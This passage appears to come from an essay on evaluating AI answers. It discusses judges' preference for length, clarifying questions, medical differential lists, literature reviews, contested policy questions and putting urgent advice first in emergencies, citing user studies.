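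There is only indirect evidence of how often model judges agree with readers about length. Research reviewed by Borisov and colleagues suggests that people often prefer short answers for simple tasks, while GPT-4 as a judge favoured the longer of two comparable answers. In one experiment, model judges preferred long answers even when they were wrong and the short ones were right. Removing the effect of length from a judge's preferences also brought its ranking of models closer to one based on people's votes. This suggests that judges overvalue length relative to voters, but it doesn't measure how often the two agree on padded or hedged answers. Instructions can also reverse the bias, as they did for Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric-free judges, which were instructed to penalise padding.

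### Cases that need judgment

If a user writes only "it doesn't work", which is ambiguous, YapBench's ideal reply is a short question asking what the problem is. A reward that counts items would favour a page of guesses about printers, passwords and routers. Asking is better when one fact would change the advice and the user can easily supply it. If waiting is risky, or only two or three situations are possible, the answer can give advice for each possible situation.

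Asking questions can also make users check the answer less carefully. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Some recommendations broke a stated requirement, such as by taking two weeks when the lock was needed within one. People who had answered questions were more satisfied, but they accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group, and spent 55 seconds reviewing each response instead of 81. Some of the extra trust was justified, since their recommendations fitted their preferences and they also accepted more of the correct ones. But the model still has to check its answer against the original request, because the user is less likely to.

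**A list of possible diagnoses.** Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain, most of whom had the help of a language model. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions people finally wrote down, 38.7% were relevant, hardly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions. They also identified a relevant condition less often than a control group who mostly used web searches or their own knowledge. Naming the right condition somewhere in a conversation wasn't enough to ensure that people chose it, though the lists weren't the only problem. People often left out symptoms, and the models date from 2024.

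A useful list ranks the conditions, gives the sign that would distinguish them, and marks any that are dangerous. What goes on the list should depend on severity as well as probability. A bleed in the brain deserves a sentence even at a 2% chance, but a strained neck muscle that unlikely usually doesn't.

A reader who requests a literature review has asked for breadth, and an obscure method may be what they were looking for. The deletion test works badly on single entries, because removing any one of forty studies changes little, though removing twenty could change the conclusion. A better check is whether each study adds a result, a method or a disagreement that the others don't. The review should also state where its author searched and what they left out. The tasks that Qin and colleagues collected include 25 that require a complete list when the supplied documents can't show where the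 list ends. In such a case, a review's claim to cover everything would be false, however many entries it had.

Suppose someone asks about a moral or political dispute, such as whether their city should ban cars from its centre. Part of the disagreement is factual, such as how much the ban would reduce pollution or hurt shops, and the answer can give probabilities for those claims. The rest is about how much weight to give clean air, convenience and the needs of people who can't walk far. A Brier score can't grade that part of the answer, because no later event will show that one weighting was correct.

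Presenting both sides can therefore be the most honest reply, as long as the reader learns what the conclusion depends on. For example, the reader might learn that someone who cares most about air quality has a strong reason to support the ban if traffic doesn't just move to the next district. A list of arguments for and against that doesn't show which ones rest on evidence would match more items but be less helpful. A developer can test for bias by asking the same question as a supporter of the ban and as an opponent, since the factual probabilities should be the same in both answers.

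In an emergency, an answer can fail because its most important sentence comes too late, even if every sentence is useful, true and consistent with the rest. The medical answer that buried its advice to call 911 is an example. A judge can test for this by reading only the first two sentences and asking what someone who stopped there would do.

An answer can be unsure of the cause and still give a clear instruction. If a sudden, severe headache has a 5% chance of being a bleed in the brain, "this is probably a migraine" is calibrated, but a reader who stops there may go to bed instead of seeking help. The answer should first tell the reader to get emergency care now, then explain that the cause is probably less serious.
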